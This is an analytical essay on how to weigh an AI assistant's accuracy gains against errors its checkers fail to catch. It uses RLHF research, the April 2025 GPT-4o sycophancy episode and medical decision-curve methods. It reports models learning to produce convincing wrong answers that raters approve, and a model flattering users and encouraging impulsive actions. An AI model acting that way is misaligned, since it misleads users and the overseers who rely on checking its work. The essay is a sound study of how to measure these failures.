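# Weighing accuracy gains against undetected errors in AI assistants

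## The question and the four outcomes of a checked answer

An AI assistant is a program, usually a large language model with some software around it, that answers questions, writes code or drafts documents. Developers release new versions every few months, and each time they and their customers have to decide whether the new version is better. People check many of the answers before anyone acts on them. For example, a programmer reads the code or a clerk looks over the summary. A mistake they spot takes some minutes to fix, while one they miss goes into the product or the file and may stay there for a long time. The natural measure, the number of correct answers, doesn't distinguish between the two.

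A new version can be right more often than its predecessor while checkers miss a larger share of its errors. Researchers have seen versions of this happen. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that a model's accuracy at school mathematics rose while hurried human judges got worse at telling its right solutions from its wrong ones. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports that people approved a larger share of a model's wrong answers after a common kind of training. Whether such a version is a net improvement depends on how many errors go undetected and how much harm each one does. The undetected errors have to be counted first, and how to count them is not obvious.

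### How raters' approval shapes a model

Wen and colleagues studied preference training, which further trains a language model towards outputs that people, or a model imitating them, rate highly. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025) describes three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. Then they show people several answers to the same prompt, record which one each person prefers, and fit a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. Finally, the first model generates many answers, the reward model scores them, and the developers adjust the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

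None of these steps requires anyone to know the right answer. Lambert points out that the preferred answer in a comparison is often not correct; it only has to be clearer, safer or less wrong than the alternative, and all the answers may be wrong. Where a program can check the result, as in much of mathematics and coding, developers can reward correctness directly, and they now do so extensively. Preference training covers the rest. People still take part in it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists "preference selection" among the jobs of its contract workers in the system card (the technical document that accompanies a release) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. AI models also supply many of the ratings, at less than a cent each against a dollar or more for a human one, and outsiders do not know the mix of human and AI ratings used for the latest models. Using AI judges doesn't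 remove the difficulty, since by Lambert's rule of thumb their ratings are less noisy than human ones but more systematically biased.

Wen and colleagues distinguish whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time approves it, and what score the reward model gives it. Developers want correct answers, but training optimizes for the reward model's score. The reward model learns from people, so it picks up their weaknesses. People in a hurry overlook subtle errors and judge long, assertive or flattering answers more leniently. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) likewise sometimes rewarded fluency, length and apparent completeness, which help errors go unnoticed.

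Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training makes such a bias worse. In their idealised account, training multiplies the starting model's probability of giving an answer *y* by e^(β*r*(*y*)), where *r* is the reward score and β measures how strongly training favours high-scoring answers, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. A trait becomes more common exactly when the answers that have it have a higher average e^(β*r*) than the answers that lack it. When β is small, this reduces to comparing average rewards. They study sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false belief, but the theorem holds for any trait that one can score.

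"Wrong but convincing" is a trait of this kind. Suppose the reward model scores correct answers above wrong ones, and polished wrong answers above clumsy ones. Training will then tend to raise both accuracy and the proportion of remaining errors that are polished. This is enough to explain the opening puzzle. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) similarly argues that when AI agents do research, the errors left after training on human review will resemble the ones people miss, and that more optimisation could make them even harder to spot.

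### Ground truth and blinded rating

Finding out whether this has happened to a particular model takes an experiment, which needs two things. One is ground truth, an independently established correct answer against which the experimenter can score both the assistant and the rater, a person who judges whether the assistant's answer is correct without seeing the true one. For questions about a long text, Wen and colleagues used as ground truth the answer chosen by three to five people who had no time limit, while their raters had three minutes. For programming problems, a solution counted as correct if it passed every test in a set, 34 on average, and raters had ten minutes to look for bugs. Ground truth in this sense is the best check available, but it can be wrong, since a program may pass every test and still fail on another input.

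Wen and colleagues also blinded the raters by not telling them whether an answer came from the model before or after preference training. Otherwise, a rater might approve more of the newer model's answers just because they expected it to be better. No rater saw the same question twice, because a second look makes judging easier.

A rater's opinion has to become a yes or no before anyone can count it. Wen and colleagues asked for confidence on a five-step scale from 0% to 100% and treated anything above 50% as approval, so a rater who answered "unsure" counted as rejecting the answer. That seems reasonable, though someone who is unsure at work may well use the answer anyway.

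### The four outcomes

With ground truth on one side and the rater's verdict on the other, every answer falls into one of four cells.

| | Rater approves | Rater rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is correct** | correct, approved answer | wrongly rejected answer |
| **Answer is wrong** | undetected error | detected error |

Six rates come out of this table. Five of them are shares of all answers:

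- accuracy, *a*: the share that is correct (the top row);
- approval rate, *A*: the share that raters judge correct (the left column);
- undetected-error share, *u*: the share that is both wrong and approved;
- wrongly rejected share, *m*: the share that is correct and yet rejected;
- rater error rate, *e*: the share on which the rater's verdict is wrong in either direction.

The sixth, the false-positive rate *f*, has a different denominator because it is the share of *wrong* answers that raters approve. The name comes from testing, where approval would be the "positive" result.

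A few identities tie the rates together:

*u* = (1 − *a*) × *f*

*e* = *u* + *m*

*A* = *a* − *m* + *u*

The last line holds because raters' approvals are the correct answers, minus those they wrongly reject, plus the errors they miss. Approval therefore exceeds accuracy whenever undetected errors outnumber wrongly rejected answers. Combining the last two lines gives *u* = (*e* + *A* − *a*) / 2, which is useful when a study reports accuracy, approval and rater error but not the individual cells.

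In this simple example with invented figures, an old model and a new model each answer the same 1,000 questions. The old model answers 60% correctly, and the new model 70%. Raters approve 90% of the correct answers from both models. They also approve 30% of the old model's wrong answers and 60% of the new model's.

| Per 1,000 answers | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and approved | 540 | 630 |
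| Wrongly rejected | 60 | 70 |
| Detected errors | 280 | 120 |
| Undetected errors | 120 | 180 |
| Accuracy, *a* | 60% | 70% |
| Approval rate, *A* | 66% | 81% |
| Rater error rate, *e* | 18% | 25% |
| False-positive rate, *f* | 30% | 60% |
| Undetected-error share, *u* | 12% | 18% |
| Wrongly rejected share, *m* | 6% | 7% |

The new model makes 100 fewer mistakes, but its users get 60 more wrong answers that they believe are correct, along with 90 more correct answers that they can use. The drop is entirely in errors that raters caught, which fell from 280 to 120.

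*f* can double without raters becoming less careful. Suppose every wrong answer is either clumsy or polished, and raters approve 10% of the clumsy ones and 70% of the polished ones. If a third of the old model's wrong answers are polished, *f* is 30%. If five sixths of the new model's are polished, *f* is 60%, even though the approval rate for each kind hasn't changed. In the terms of Shapira and colleagues, the odds that a wrong answer is polished rather than clumsy have risen from 1:2 to 5:1, and training produces that shift when e^(β*r*) is on average ten times as large for polished wrong answers as for clumsy ones.

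### Fooled more often, or more errors let through?

The rate *f* describes how badly checking fails when the rater is given a wrong answer, but not how often answers are wrong. The undetected-error share, *u*, reflects both. People confuse the two rates because both seem to measure only how badly checking fails.

Suppose the new model's accuracy had risen to 90%, with *f* still at 60%. It would give 100 wrong answers in 1,000, and raters would approve 60 of them. Undetected errors would fall from 120 to 60, although raters would be twice as likely to approve any given wrong answer. Someone who saw only the false-positive rates would think the new model was worse for users, even though far fewer wrong answers would reach them. At 80% accuracy the two effects would cancel, because raters would approve 120 of 200 wrong answers, the same number as with the old model.

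Writing *a*₀ and *f*₀ for the old model and *a*₁ and *f*₁ for the new one, the undetected-error share rises only if

*f*₁ / *f*₀ > (1 − *a*₀) / (1 − *a*₁)

Undetected errors increase only if *f* grows by a larger factor than the share of wrong answers shrinks. In the main example, *f* doubles while wrong answers fall from 400 to 300, a factor of 1.33, so undetected errors rise by half. In the variant with 90% accuracy, *f* also doubles, but wrong answers shrink by a factor of four, so undetected errors fall by half.

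Raters can at most approve all of a model's wrong answers, so *u* cannot exceed 1 − *a*. The old model's undetected errors make up 12% of its answers, so a successor with an accuracy above 88% could not do worse, however persuasive its mistakes. Large gains in accuracy therefore rule out an increase in undetected errors, at least when both models answer the same questions and a fair number of the old model's errors went undetected, but modest gains may not.

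Readers may also confuse the false-positive rate with the share of approved answers that are wrong. The new model's false-positive rate is 60%, but raters approve 810 of its answers and 180 of those are wrong, which is 22%.

*f* can rise even if a model's mistakes have not become more convincing. When a model improves, it probably starts getting the easier questions right first, so its remaining wrong answers are on harder questions, where raters also do worse. Wen and colleagues guarded against this by computing the false-positive rate only on questions that both models got wrong. That rate helps show whether training made errors harder to see, but multiplying it by 1 − *a* would not give the undetected-error share, which depends on how raters treat all of a model's wrong answers, including those on questions that the other model got right.

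## Why accuracy and approval cannot decide, and how error weights can

Measuring the undetected-error share, *u*, requires comparing raters' verdicts with ground truth, answer by answer. Developers often have two figures that are easier to obtain: accuracy on a benchmark, where a program compares answers with a key, and approval from users or hired raters. Even if both rise from one version to the next, the new version may not be better, because the same two figures are consistent with either a large fall or a large rise in undetected errors.

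### What accuracy and approval leave open

Rearranging the identity *A* = *a* − *m* + *u* gives

*u* − *m* = *A* − *a*

Accuracy and approval therefore fix the gap between undetected errors and wrongly rejected answers, but not the size of either. The new model in the example has an accuracy of 70% and an approval rate of 81%, so the gap is 11 points. Any *u* and *m* that differ by 11 points will fit, as long as no cell of the four-outcome table goes below zero. Since *m* cannot be negative, *u* is at least 11%. Since only 30% of the answers are wrong, *u* is at most 30%. In general,

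max(0, *A* − *a*) ≤ *u* ≤ min(*A*, 1 − *a*)

Three quite different groups of raters could produce the same two figures for this model.

| Per 1,000 answers | Lowest possible *u* | The example | Highest possible *u* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and approved | 700 | 630 | 510 |
| Wrongly rejected | 0 | 70 | 190 |
| Detected errors | 190 | 120 | 0 |
| Undetected errors | 110 | 180 | 300 |
| Rater error rate, *e* | 11% | 25% | 49% |

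In the left-hand column, raters approve every correct answer and catch nearly two thirds of the wrong ones. In the right-hand column, they catch no errors and reject more than a quarter of the correct answers. Real raters will usually be somewhere in between, but we can't tell where from the two figures.

For the old model, with an accuracy of 60% and an approval rate of 66%, *u* can be anywhere from 6% to 40%. Switching to the new model could therefore have cut undetected errors from 400 per 1,000 answers to 110, or raised them from 60 to 300. The figures alone would rule out a rise only if the new model's accuracy were above 94%, because it would then make fewer total errors than the old model's minimum number of undetected errors.

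The less accurate of two models can also receive more approval. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two AI judges, in place of human raters, assess the reasoning of two small models on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Gemma 3 12B got 76.6% of the questions right and Qwen 2.5 7B got 71.8%, yet one judge's approval rate was 12.7 percentage points lower for Gemma than for Qwen, and the other's was 11.5 points lower.

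Fiedler also measured, on a separate third of the questions, how the judges treated right and wrong answers. Both judges rejected about a quarter of Gemma's correct answers and less than 3% of Qwen's. Combining these measurements with each model's accuracy gives rough undetected-error shares of 15% for Gemma and 17% for Qwen with one judge, and about 13% for both with the other. Gemma, the more accurate model, therefore had lower approval almost entirely because the judges rejected its correct answers. Choosing by approval rate alone would have meant picking the less accurate model with no clear reduction in undetected errors.

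The missing figure is the rater error rate, *e*, which is the sum of *u* and *m*. Together with their difference, it gives the earlier formula for *u* and a matching one for *m*:

*u* = (*e* + *A* − *a*) / 2

*m* = (*e* − *A* + *a*) / 2

For the new model, *u* is (25 + 81 − 70) / 2 = 18% and *m* is (25 − 81 + 70) / 2 = 7%.

All three rates have to come from the same answers and the same raters, so a benchmark score can't be paired with thumbs-up counts from the general public. If a study rounds each rate to the nearest whole point, the calculated *u* can be off by up to 0.75 points for each model, and the change between models by up to 1.5 points. The rater error rate, *e*, can't replace the other two rates, because a model that produced only obvious nonsense would have an *e* of zero.

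### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI learned in public how much good scores and satisfied users can mislead. Over 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. By Sunday 27 April, it had decided that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

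OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks before release. The company ran the model on fixed sets of test questions covering areas such as mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. It treated the results as a proxy for usefulness, and they generally looked good. It then gave the new model to a small number of users in an A/B test and compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. The users seemed to like the update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries's New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025) reports, citing four employees, that users were also more likely to come back to this version daily.

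Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, so it had no measurement to weigh against the favorable ones. It released the update because the user signals were positive, and later described this as "the wrong call".

User approval also played a part in training, since the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had already said that it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

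The case only partly illustrates the problem of undetected errors, because it concerned flattery more than factual mistakes. The model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. When a user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea had potential. Such a reply can't be checked against an answer key, and OpenAI published no figures for accuracy or undetected errors. The episode shows that a developer may withdraw a model within days even if it did well on the developer's tests and pleased the users who tried it.

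According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI restored a version from March that Sam Altman, the chief executive, also counted among the too sycophantic ones. The company didn't go back further because it didn't want to lose gains in mathematics, science and coding. It accepted some sycophancy in return for better answers in those subjects, and nothing in its accounts suggests that it had assigned a weight to either. It did change its rules so that problems such as hallucination and deception can block a release even when A/B tests look good. GPT-4o stayed in use for some time before OpenAI set its retirement for 13 February 2026 (Fortune, 2026).

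### Putting a weight on each outcome

Weighing accuracy gains against undetected errors requires a common unit. One correct, approved answer can serve as that unit, which gives each of the four outcomes a value.

| | Rater approves | Rater rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is correct** | +1 | 0 |
| **Answer is wrong** | −*w* | −*d* |

Here *w* is the error weight, the cost of one undetected error, and *d* is the cost of a detected one, such as the minutes a clerk spends repairing a bad summary. The share of correct, approved answers is *a* − *m*, and the share of detected errors is 1 − *a* − *u*. The average value of an answer, its utility, is therefore

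*U* = (*a* − *m*) − *d*(1 − *a* − *u*) − *wu*

Writing Δ for the new model's figure minus the old model's, the change in utility is

Δ*U* = Δ*a* − Δ*m* + *d*(Δ*a* + Δ*u*) − *w*Δ*u*

The third term is the saving on detected errors. Their number falls by Δ*a* because the model makes fewer mistakes, and by a further Δ*u* because raters miss more of those that remain. When Δ*u* is positive, setting Δ*U* to zero and solving for *w* gives the break-even weight, at which the two models are equally good:

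*w*\* = [Δ*a* − Δ*m* + *d*(Δ*a* + Δ*u*)] / Δ*u*

In the example, accuracy rises by 10 points, wrongly rejected answers by 1 point and undetected errors by 6 points. If detected errors cost nothing, the break-even weight is (0.10 − 0.01) / 0.06 = 1.5. The new model is better if an undetected error does less than one and a half times as much harm as a correct answer does good, and worse if it does more. (With *d* = 0, *U* is the quantity that evaluators of medical tests call net benefit.)

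| Utility per 1,000 answers, *d* = 0 | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| *w* = 0 | 540 | 630 |
| *w* = 1 | 420 | 450 |
| *w* = 1.5 | 360 | 360 |
| *w* = 3 | 180 | 90 |
| *w* = 5 | −60 | −270 |

In the last row, both models do more harm than good, which can be easy to miss when comparing only the two versions with each other. The old model stops being worth using when *w* passes 4.5, and the new one when *w* passes 3.5.

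Suppose that each detected error has a weight of 0.2. The new model produces 160 fewer of them per 1,000 answers, which reduces the total penalty by 32 units, and the break-even weight for undetected errors rises to (90 + 32) / 60, or about 2.03. If a correct summary saves a clerk ten minutes and catching and fixing a bad one takes two, the new model is the better choice as long as an undetected error loses less than about 20 minutes on average. The actual loss has to be determined from the work at hand, because neither the experiment nor the formula can provide it.

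The formula also brings out what people assume when they rank models by approval rate. Correct, approved answers are all the approved answers minus the undetected errors, so with *d* = 0 the utility is

*U* = *A* − (1 + *w*)*u*

This equals the approval rate only if *w* is −1. Choosing the model with the highest approval rate therefore means valuing an undetected error as much as a correct answer.

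### Keeping the costs consistent

All four values must be measured from the same baseline, which here is the position of a user who never received the answer. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives an example of this going wrong, a table supplied with a set of German credit data. In the table, a bank loses 5 by lending to someone who defaults, 1 by refusing someone who would have repaid, and nothing by refusing someone who would have defaulted. But either refusal leaves the bank's money unchanged, so both must have the same value. The table wrongly counts the missed profit as a loss.

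The equivalent mistake here would be to score a wrongly rejected answer at −1 because the user lost something useful. The user has only missed the +1. Subtracting a point as well would count the same loss twice and lower the break-even weight in the example from 1.5 to 1.33.

Elkan's point also casts some doubt on *d*. If a rater who rejects an answer simply does the job again, the rejection takes the same extra work whether the answer was right or wrong, so a wrongly rejected answer should carry the weight *d* too. This hardly matters in the example, where the break-even weight at *d* = 0.2 falls from 2.03 to 2.0. It could matter more with raters who reject many correct answers. A separate weight for detected errors makes most sense where a real mistake leaves something to clean up, as when an assistant has already changed a file.

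Whatever the value of *d*, *w* has to be larger. If the two are equal, the cost terms merge and *u* drops out:

*U* = (*a* − *m*) − *d*(1 − *a*)

If finding a mistake is counted as being as bad as living with it, catching errors gains nothing, while rejecting correct answers still does harm. Approval is then never worse than rejection and sometimes better, so the best policy would be to approve everything unread. Elkan points out that, in general, an option never needs to be chosen if another is at least as good in every case.

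If users approve every answer, *m* is zero and the more accurate model is always the better choice. So accuracy is the right measure for users who lose no more from a missed error than from a caught one. This may be close to true for someone asking for birthday party ideas, but it is hardly true for a programmer whose code goes to customers.

### When one model wins at every weight

Sometimes the choice between two models doesn't depend on *w*. When *d* = 0, a model's utility plotted against *w* is a straight line that starts at the share of correct, approved answers and drops by *u* for each unit of *w*. Two such lines cross at a positive weight only if the model that starts higher also drops faster. If the new model has more correct, approved answers and no more undetected errors, it has higher utility at every weight.

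This happens in the earlier variants of the example, in which the new model's accuracy rises to 80% or 90% and raters still approve 90% of its correct answers and 60% of its wrong ones. In the first variant, undetected errors stay the same and people get 180 more usable correct answers per 1,000. In the second, undetected errors halve and people get 270 more usable correct answers per 1,000. No value of *w* would make the old model preferable in either variant.

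The result is very different if accuracy rises only from 60% to 62%, with the same approval rates for right and wrong answers. The new model would then add 18 correct, approved answers and 108 undetected errors per 1,000 answers, so the break-even weight would be 0.17. Few users who check answers could believe that an undetected error does less than a fifth as much harm as a correct, approved answer does good, as they would have to in order to prefer the new model.

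When detected errors have a cost, only weights above *d* make sense, and it helps to write the break-even weight as

*w*\* = *d* + [(1 + *d*)Δ*a* − Δ*m*] / Δ*u*

If the expression in square brackets is positive and Δ*u* is zero or negative, the new model is better at every weight above *d*. If the expression is negative and Δ*u* is zero or positive, the old model is better at every such weight. Otherwise the choice depends on *w*, and someone has to estimate it well enough to know whether it is above or below the break-even weight.

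### Errors that coincide

Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, reject accuracy as a test for deployment in a different setting, where AI systems guess what their teammates want and act on the guess without anyone checking it. If acting on a correct guess is worth 1 and acting on a wrong one is worth −*c*, acting is better than doing nothing only when accuracy exceeds *c* / (1 + *c*). This threshold is 50% when *c* is 1 and 83% when *c* is 5, so a system that is accurate enough for one job may be harmful in another.

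In experiments, an accuracy threshold wrongly rejected some deployments and wrongly approved others. In a task-assignment game, it rejected deployments of trained classifiers in 33 of 35 combinations of classifier and level of harm, although these deployments were useful because the classifiers seldom made the more harmful kind of mistake. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, it approved deployments of language models that made the team perform worse.

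Errors that coincide caused the trouble in Hanabi, and they also limit the utility formula, which adds up the harm from each answer separately. Suppose two copies of a model each misread a situation 20% of the time, and harm follows only if both do. Both misread it 4% of the time if their errors are independent, but 20% of the time if they always err together, although each copy's accuracy is the same in either case.

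Better models reduced shared errors less than individual ones. Beaumaster and Schrater found that the error rate on teammates about whom the models had some evidence fell from 32% with GPT-5.4-mini to 11% with Claude Opus 5.5. The chance that three observers all misread the same teammate fell only from 16% to 9%. If their errors had been independent, it would have fallen from 3.4% to 0.15%. A company that uses several AI systems to check one another's work should therefore measure undetected errors for the whole arrangement, because it can't safely work them out from the error rate of each part.

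### Accepting an answer or doing the work oneself

So far a rejected answer has been worth zero or slightly less. But the user often then does the job alone, and the result has its own value. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2021) includes that value in the payoffs. In its model, a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, recommends a decision and gives a confidence score. The user either accepts the recommendation without checking it or ignores it and solves the problem alone. Solving the problem carries a penalty of λ for the effort, and a wrong final decision carries a penalty of β, whoever made it.

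| | Final decision is correct | Final decision is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Accept** | 1 | −β |
| **Solve** | 1 − λ | −β − λ |

The user is assumed to be rational and to take the reported confidence, *p*, as the true probability that the recommendation is right. Accepting is then worth *p* − (1 − *p*)β on average. Solving is worth *a* − (1 − *a*)β − λ, where *a* stands, in this model only, for the person's own accuracy. Comparing the two shows that the user should accept when

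*p* ≥ *a* − λ / (1 + β)

With λ at 0.5 and β at 1, a person who never makes mistakes should accept when confidence is at least 75%. If β, the penalty for a wrong decision, rises to 5, the threshold rises to about 92%. With β back at 1, the threshold for someone who is right only 80% of the time is 55%.

The flawless person earns 0.5 by working alone, so accepting a correct recommendation gains 0.5 and accepting a wrong one loses 1.5. The error weight *w* is therefore 1.5/0.5 = 3, even though β is only 1. The weight is higher when the assistant saves people less work. If working alone took only 0.1 in effort, *w* would be 19, because a correct recommendation would gain only 0.1 and a wrong one would lose 1.9.

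The model also explains how a less accurate classifier can be more useful. A classifier's mistakes do no harm when the user ignores it, so the user may be better off with one that is less accurate in those cases but more often both confident and right in the others.

Bansal and colleagues tested the idea on two artificial datasets and four real ones, covering credit (two datasets), reoffending and deaths in hospital. They trained a linear classifier and a small neural network on each, first in the usual way, for accuracy, and then for expected team utility. The users were simulated and flawless, with λ at 0.5 and β at 1. Accuracy fell in 11 of the 12 comparisons, and expected utility rose in 10. For the linear classifier on the hospital data, accuracy slipped from 88.1% to 87.7% while expected utility went from 0.694 to 0.760. On an artificial dataset designed to illustrate the argument,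 accuracy dropped from 85.8% to 69.3% and expected utility rose from 0.524 to 0.626, going by the paper's tables. (Its text gives 0.606.)

However, realised utility, which scores each decision by what actually happened, fell in 9 of the 12 comparisons. In the hospital comparison, it fell from 0.800 to 0.765. All three increases were on artificial data.

Part of the reason seems to be how the paper calculates expected utility. An accepted recommendation earns credit according to the classifier's confidence in the true answer. If 80% of the accepted recommendations are right, a classifier that reports 80% confidence in each scores 0.36, while one that reports 100% confidence scores 0.6, even though the user makes the same decisions. Retraining produced more high-confidence predictions, so some of the gain may come from higher confidence rather than better decisions.

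Bansal and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to a mismatch between the training objective and the measure of success. To check that it wasn't just poor optimisation, they searched exhaustively for the best linear classifier on versions of the data reduced to two features, and the discrepancy persisted. When they searched for the classifier with the highest realised utility instead, they beat the standard classifier on four of the six datasets, but the gains on the two real datasets among those four were only 0.005 and 0.007. The claim that the most accurate model isn't always the best one to work with is logically sound, but these experiments give little reason to think the effect is large on real data, and they involved no human users.

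Real users also have to learn when to trust an assistant, and an update can undo what they have learned. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) points out that a more accurate version may make new mistakes on cases where people had come to rely on the old one. Standard training methods didn't prevent this in three high-stakes domains, and the paper proposes penalising new errors during retraining. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) derives a similar result: a less accurate model can lead to better joint decisions if its confidence better indicates when it is wrong. In the mathematical model of *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026), a more capable AI can make the human-AI pair less accurate when it draws on much the same evidence as the person, who then counts that evidence twice.

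## Measures borrowed from the evaluation of medical tests

Doctors often have to choose between a test that finds more disease and one that raises fewer false alarms. Statisticians describe a test by its sensitivity, the share of people with the disease who test positive, and its specificity, the share of people without it who test negative. If one test has higher sensitivity and the other has higher specificity, the choice also depends on how bad each kind of error is, since a missed cancer and a needless biopsy are rarely equally bad. An AI assistant that gives more correct answers but also makes more errors that users don't notice presents much the same problem. Most of the medical measures can be applied to this problem, though some give wrong results unless adapted.

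*Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models, molecular markers, and diagnostic tests* (Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg, 2016) uses a hypothetical group of 100 men with a raised level of PSA, a protein in the blood that can indicate prostate cancer. Twenty-five of them have an aggressive cancer. Performing a biopsy on every man would find all 25 cancers but put 75 men through the procedure unnecessarily. Using a second blood marker would limit biopsies to 72 men, 22 with the cancer and 50 without. The marker would therefore miss three cancers and spare 25 men an unnecessary biopsy.

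To compare the two policies, Vickers and his co-authors ask how many men a urologist would biopsy to find one aggressive cancer. If the limit is ten, the urologist accepts nine needless biopsies for each cancer found, so each needless biopsy counts as a ninth of a cancer. Biopsying everyone then scores 25 − 75/9 = 16.7 per 100 men, slightly higher than the marker's 22 − 50/9 = 16.4. The gap widens to 21.1 against 19.4 if the urologist would do 20 biopsies to find one cancer.

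### Net benefit and the threshold probability

This score, called net benefit, is measured in cancers found. A score of 16.4 per 100 men is worth as much as finding 164 cancers in 1,000 men with no unnecessary biopsies.

A limit of ten biopsies per cancer amounts to a threshold probability of 10%, the lowest risk at which this urologist would still do a biopsy. Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, write it as *p* = *L* / (*L* + *P*), where *P* is the profit from treating someone who has the disease and *L* the loss from treating someone who doesn't. Beaumaster and Schrater's threshold for acting on a guess has the same form. With *P* set to 1, *L* is the error weight, and

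*w* = *p* / (1 − *p*)

Vickers, Cronin and Gönen (2013), in *A simple decision analytic solution to the comparison of two binary diagnostic tests*, use this to find the threshold at which two tests are equally good. The threshold odds, *p* / (1 − *p*), equal the difference in sensitivity divided by the difference in specificity, multiplied by the odds of having the disease. The more sensitive test is better below that threshold, and the more specific one above it. Biopsy for everyone works like a test with 100% sensitivity and 0% specificity, while the marker has 88% and 33%. The differences are 12 and 33.3 points and the odds of disease are 25 to 75, so the threshold odds are 0.36 × 1/3 = 0.12, or a probability of about 11%. A urologist with a threshold of 10% is just below it, which is why the result was so close.

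For a checked answer, the rater is the test. The "disease" is whatever makes acting worthwhile, which here means that the answer is correct.

| Medical test | Checked answer |
|---|---|
| Patient | Answer |
| Has the disease | Is correct |
| Positive test result | Rater's approval |
| Treatment | Acting on the answer |
| Prevalence of the disease | Accuracy, *a* |
| Sensitivity | Share of correct answers that raters approve |
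| 1 − specificity | False-positive rate, *f* |

Net benefit is then (*a* − *m*) − *wu*, the general utility formula with no cost for detected errors.

Missing a cancer is much worse than doing a needless biopsy, so doctors act on small probabilities and *w* is well below 1. With AI assistants, acting on a wrong answer is often worse than doing without a correct one, which makes *w* greater than 1 and the threshold greater than 50%. A threshold of 75% corresponds to a weight of 3, 90% to 9, and 99% to 99, so when the threshold is already high, a small change in it changes the weight a lot.

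People may find a threshold easier to state than a weight. A lawyer might say, for example, that if more than one citation in ten is wrong, it would be better to look them all up without the assistant. The threshold is then 90%. It doesn't have to be exact, and Vickers and his co-authors recommend settling on a reasonable range. In their example, a urologist has a threshold of about 10% for doing a biopsy and can imagine colleagues acting at 6% or 7%. The urologist thinks nobody should have a biopsy at a risk below 5%, partly because about 4% of biopsies cause an infection, and can't imagine many patients refusing one at a risk above 20%.

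The range also depends on whose losses count. Mallett, Halligan and colleagues (2012), in *Interpreting diagnostic accuracy studies for patient care*, point out that healthcare funders may weigh false alarms differently from patients or clinicians. A company that buys an assistant and the customers affected by the assistant's mistakes could disagree in the same way.

### Decision curves for the old and the new model

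A decision curve shows net benefit at each threshold probability. In the running example, the new model's curve starts higher, at 0.63 against 0.54, but falls faster. The two cross at a threshold of 60%, which corresponds to the break-even weight of 1.5. Both curves keep getting steeper, because *w* grows without limit as the threshold approaches 100%.

Decision curves also include two simple policies, treating everyone and treating nobody, which here mean using every answer unchecked and using no answers. Using no answers scores zero at every threshold. Using every answer from the new model scores 0.7 − 0.3*w*, which is always higher than the same policy scores with the less accurate old model.

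| Threshold, *p* | Weight, *w* | Old model, checked | New model, checked | New model, unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 3 | 0.18 | 0.09 | −0.20 |
| 80% | 4 | 0.06 | −0.09 | −0.50 |
| 90% | 9 | −0.54 | −0.99 | −2.00 |

Up to a threshold of about 37%, the best policy is to use the new model without checking it, since raters would reject too many correct answers relative to the errors they catch. From 37% to 60%, it is best to use the new model with checking, and from 60% to about 82%, the old model with checking. Above 82%, it is best to use neither model.

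The new model's curve reaches zero at 78% and the old model's at 82%, which are the shares of each model's approved answers that are correct (630 of 810 and 540 of 660). A user who needs to be 90% sure shouldn't act on a rater's approval that is right only about 80% of the time. At that threshold, both models score worse than using no answers, with −0.54 for the old one and −0.99 for the new one. The same can happen in medicine. Vickers and his co-authors cite a study of British patients in which the well-established Framingham model of heart-disease risk had zero or negative net benefit at one widely used threshold.

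Checking also takes time. To account for the burden of a medical test, Vickers and his co-authors ask how many tests a doctor would do, at most, to find one case if the test were perfect. A doctor who would order at most 30 scans subtracts 1/30 from the net benefit. Similarly, someone who would read at most ten answers to get one usable answer should subtract 0.1 from the score of each checked model. The scores of the two checked models still cross at 60%, but using the new model without checking is now best up to a threshold of about 59%, so the choice is almost entirely between the new model without checking and the old model with it.

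These curves assume that raters approve the same answers whatever the stakes. When a statistical model reports a risk, evaluators move the cut-off with the threshold, so at a threshold of 20% only patients with a risk of at least 20% count as positive. Someone who needs to be 90% sure would presumably demand more confidence than the 50% cut-off that Wen and colleagues used, so fixed verdicts may make both models look worse at high thresholds than they would be with careful users. Researchers who record raters' confidence could recount the approvals at a stricter cut-off.

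### Why the weighted comparison fails

An older measure, the weighted comparison, comes from Moons, Stijnen and colleagues (1997), in *Application of Treatment Thresholds to Diagnostic-test Evaluation*, who illustrated their method with data on the diagnosis of blood clots in the lungs. It combines the differences between two tests into one number:

WC = Δsensitivity + [(1 − π) / π] × *w* × Δspecificity

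Here π is the prevalence, and *w* is again the cost of a false positive relative to the value of a true positive.

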